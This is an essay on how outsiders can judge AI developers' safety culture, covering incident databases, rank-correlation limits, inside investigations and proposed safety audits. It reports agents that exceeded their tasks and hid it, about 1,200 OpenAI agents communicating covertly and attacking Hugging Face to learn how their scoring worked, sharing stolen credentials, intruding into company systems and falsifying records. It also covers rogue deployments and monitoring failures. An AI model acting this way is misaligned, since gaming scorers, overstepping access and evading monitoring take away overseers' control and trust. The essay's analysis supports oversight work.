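Incident records can present near misses as harms and count one event several times. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025) classifies the open database as a direct harm to users' privacy, although the only people known to have looked inside were the researchers who reported it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, generates such summaries with AI. It recorded the Meta case at least three times, so a simple count would give Meta three incidents for one event. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security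 Breach During Testing* (2026) describes an event without damage. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), from the same day, describes changes to the victim's systems. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) combines Meta's case with others from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Near misses are worth collecting if they are labelled as such. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to hide this. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so routine checks could have caught them all. Small, frequent events like these might one day be as useful to AI research as minor injuries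 were to factory research, but METR can only list the cases it hears about.

Trout and colleagues want compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a system for anonymous, voluntary reports, modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation. Compulsory disclosure would reduce the advantage that secretive companies now have. Anonymous reports would help people learn from mistakes but would not help customers compare suppliers, because the reports would not name the companies.

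### Ten developers are too few

Even with perfect records, there are too few developers for statistics to settle the question soon. Suppose a researcher ranks ten developers by their safety grades and again by how few incidents they had for their exposure. The usual measure of agreement between two such lists is Spearman's rank correlation:

rank correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

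Here *n* is the number of developers, which is ten, so the divisor is 990. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. It differs significantly from zero at the 5% level only if it is above about 0.65 or below about −0.65.

That standard is hard to meet. If six developers are three places out and the other four are one place out, the squared differences add up to 58 and the correlation is 0.648, right at the threshold for significance. A weaker signal could still be useful, but a study of ten developers would usually miss it. If grades were related to failures only as strongly as safety climate is to later injuries, the study would have about a 10% chance of detecting the relationship. Finding no significant correlation would therefore not be a reason to ignore the grades.

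The real data are worse than this example. Most developers have no known incidents or only one or two, so much of the incident ranking would consist of ties, and a single new disclosure could rearrange it. The cases that involve Irregular are not independent of one another. Researchers can also choose among eight correlations, because there are four sets of scores for published documents and conduct, and each can be compared with both security incidents and safety failures. If those correlations were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant by luck would be about a third.

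More years of data would help only slowly, because the companies, their models and the scoring methods all keep changing. For now, outsiders can learn more by studying one company closely than by comparing ten.

### What investigators learned from inside

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and private reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent one another.

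OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. According to early reports, the aim was to steal the test answers, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They anticipated that the scorer might check how they had obtained their answers and disqualify them, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small falsifications by the agents.

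Outsiders could not have learned any of this from resignations, safety frameworks or index grades. Much of it surprised even people who study the subject. One of the investigators calls the attack an "absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The investigation shows much more about the agents than about OpenAI's safety culture. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response, the parts that would show whether managers had ignored warnings. Scientific American reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the agents had been sharing stolen credentials and assignments for weeks, and that they rebuilt their message board after the company deleted it. Attack Surface AI mentions media reports that somebody had warned OpenAI about its training approach, and an anonymous insider's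 claim that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If these reports are right, OpenAI's treatment of the warnings was the most informative sign of its culture, but outsiders learned of the warnings only after the attack.

METR had come closer to a forecast before July. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but not the means to make them hard to shut down.

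That was a useful warning about the industry, but it didn't help outsiders choose between the four companies. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons. It also let any company withdraw without announcement until that company approved the release of its private information, and it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its assessment. METR disclosed all this and explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies. But if outsiders hear only about companies that chose to stay, a reassuring report is weaker evidence than it would be if no company could leave.

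Inside access can also reassure people about the wrong danger. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reported no confirmed sabotage in the institute's tests of four earlier models. That result may well have been correct, but it concerned different models and different behaviour from those the institute encountered in July.

In an unusually frank report on its own failure, the institute said it had decided to allow internet access when models were weaker and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as they improved. It also had no system for monitoring this test in real time. OpenAI's monitoring had failed in a similar way, and Anthropic and Irregular had not watched their logs in real time either. Since even an institute that exists to test AI safety had this weakness, it was probably common in the field, so outsiders can't use it to judge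 which developer is the most careless.

### Auditing safety culture

In January 2026, half a year before these disclosures, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposed a more regular form of inside access. Independent auditors would check AI companies' claims about safety and security, and compare the companies' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and wider social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole organisation, including models that only its staff can use, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

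The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second requires more private information and an assessment of the whole company, and is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

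Auditors would examine safety culture in depth from time to time, on the assumption that it changes slowly, and again after events such as a serious incident or a major release. They could interview staff, read records of how managers made decisions and see how the company divides its computing power. Automated checks would track the things that change daily.

Auditors with access to a developer's internal records could test claims that outsiders can only argue about. For example, they could have compared the computing power that Jan Leike's team at OpenAI received with what the company had promised it. They could also pick several recent launches and check whether anyone had objected, who had answered and whether the launch date had moved. Those findings would be much better evidence of managers' commitment to safety than a policy document.

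Employees may be as guarded with an auditor as the nurses in Edmondson's study were with managers they feared. Auditors should therefore choose interviewees at random and keep their answers confidential.

An audit of this breadth might have caught the fault in Irregular's tests. Anthropic says careful checks of every route to the internet before testing would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and an auditor could have asked whether anyone had done these checks. But the auditor might equally have missed the fault, as the two companies did, if the auditor had accepted their belief that the environment was closed.

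Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. Their case for independent auditors is still sound, and METR's account of how it depends on good relations with AI companies supports it. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and use standard terms that stop a company from seeking out a lenient auditor. Nobody has yet shown that an audit of safety culture predicts failures at AI developers.

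The proposal would also make an audit's conclusions lapse when their assumptions stop being true. For instance, an auditor who had approved the UK institute's internet access for an earlier generation of models would have had to review that access again before the institute tested Mythos 5.
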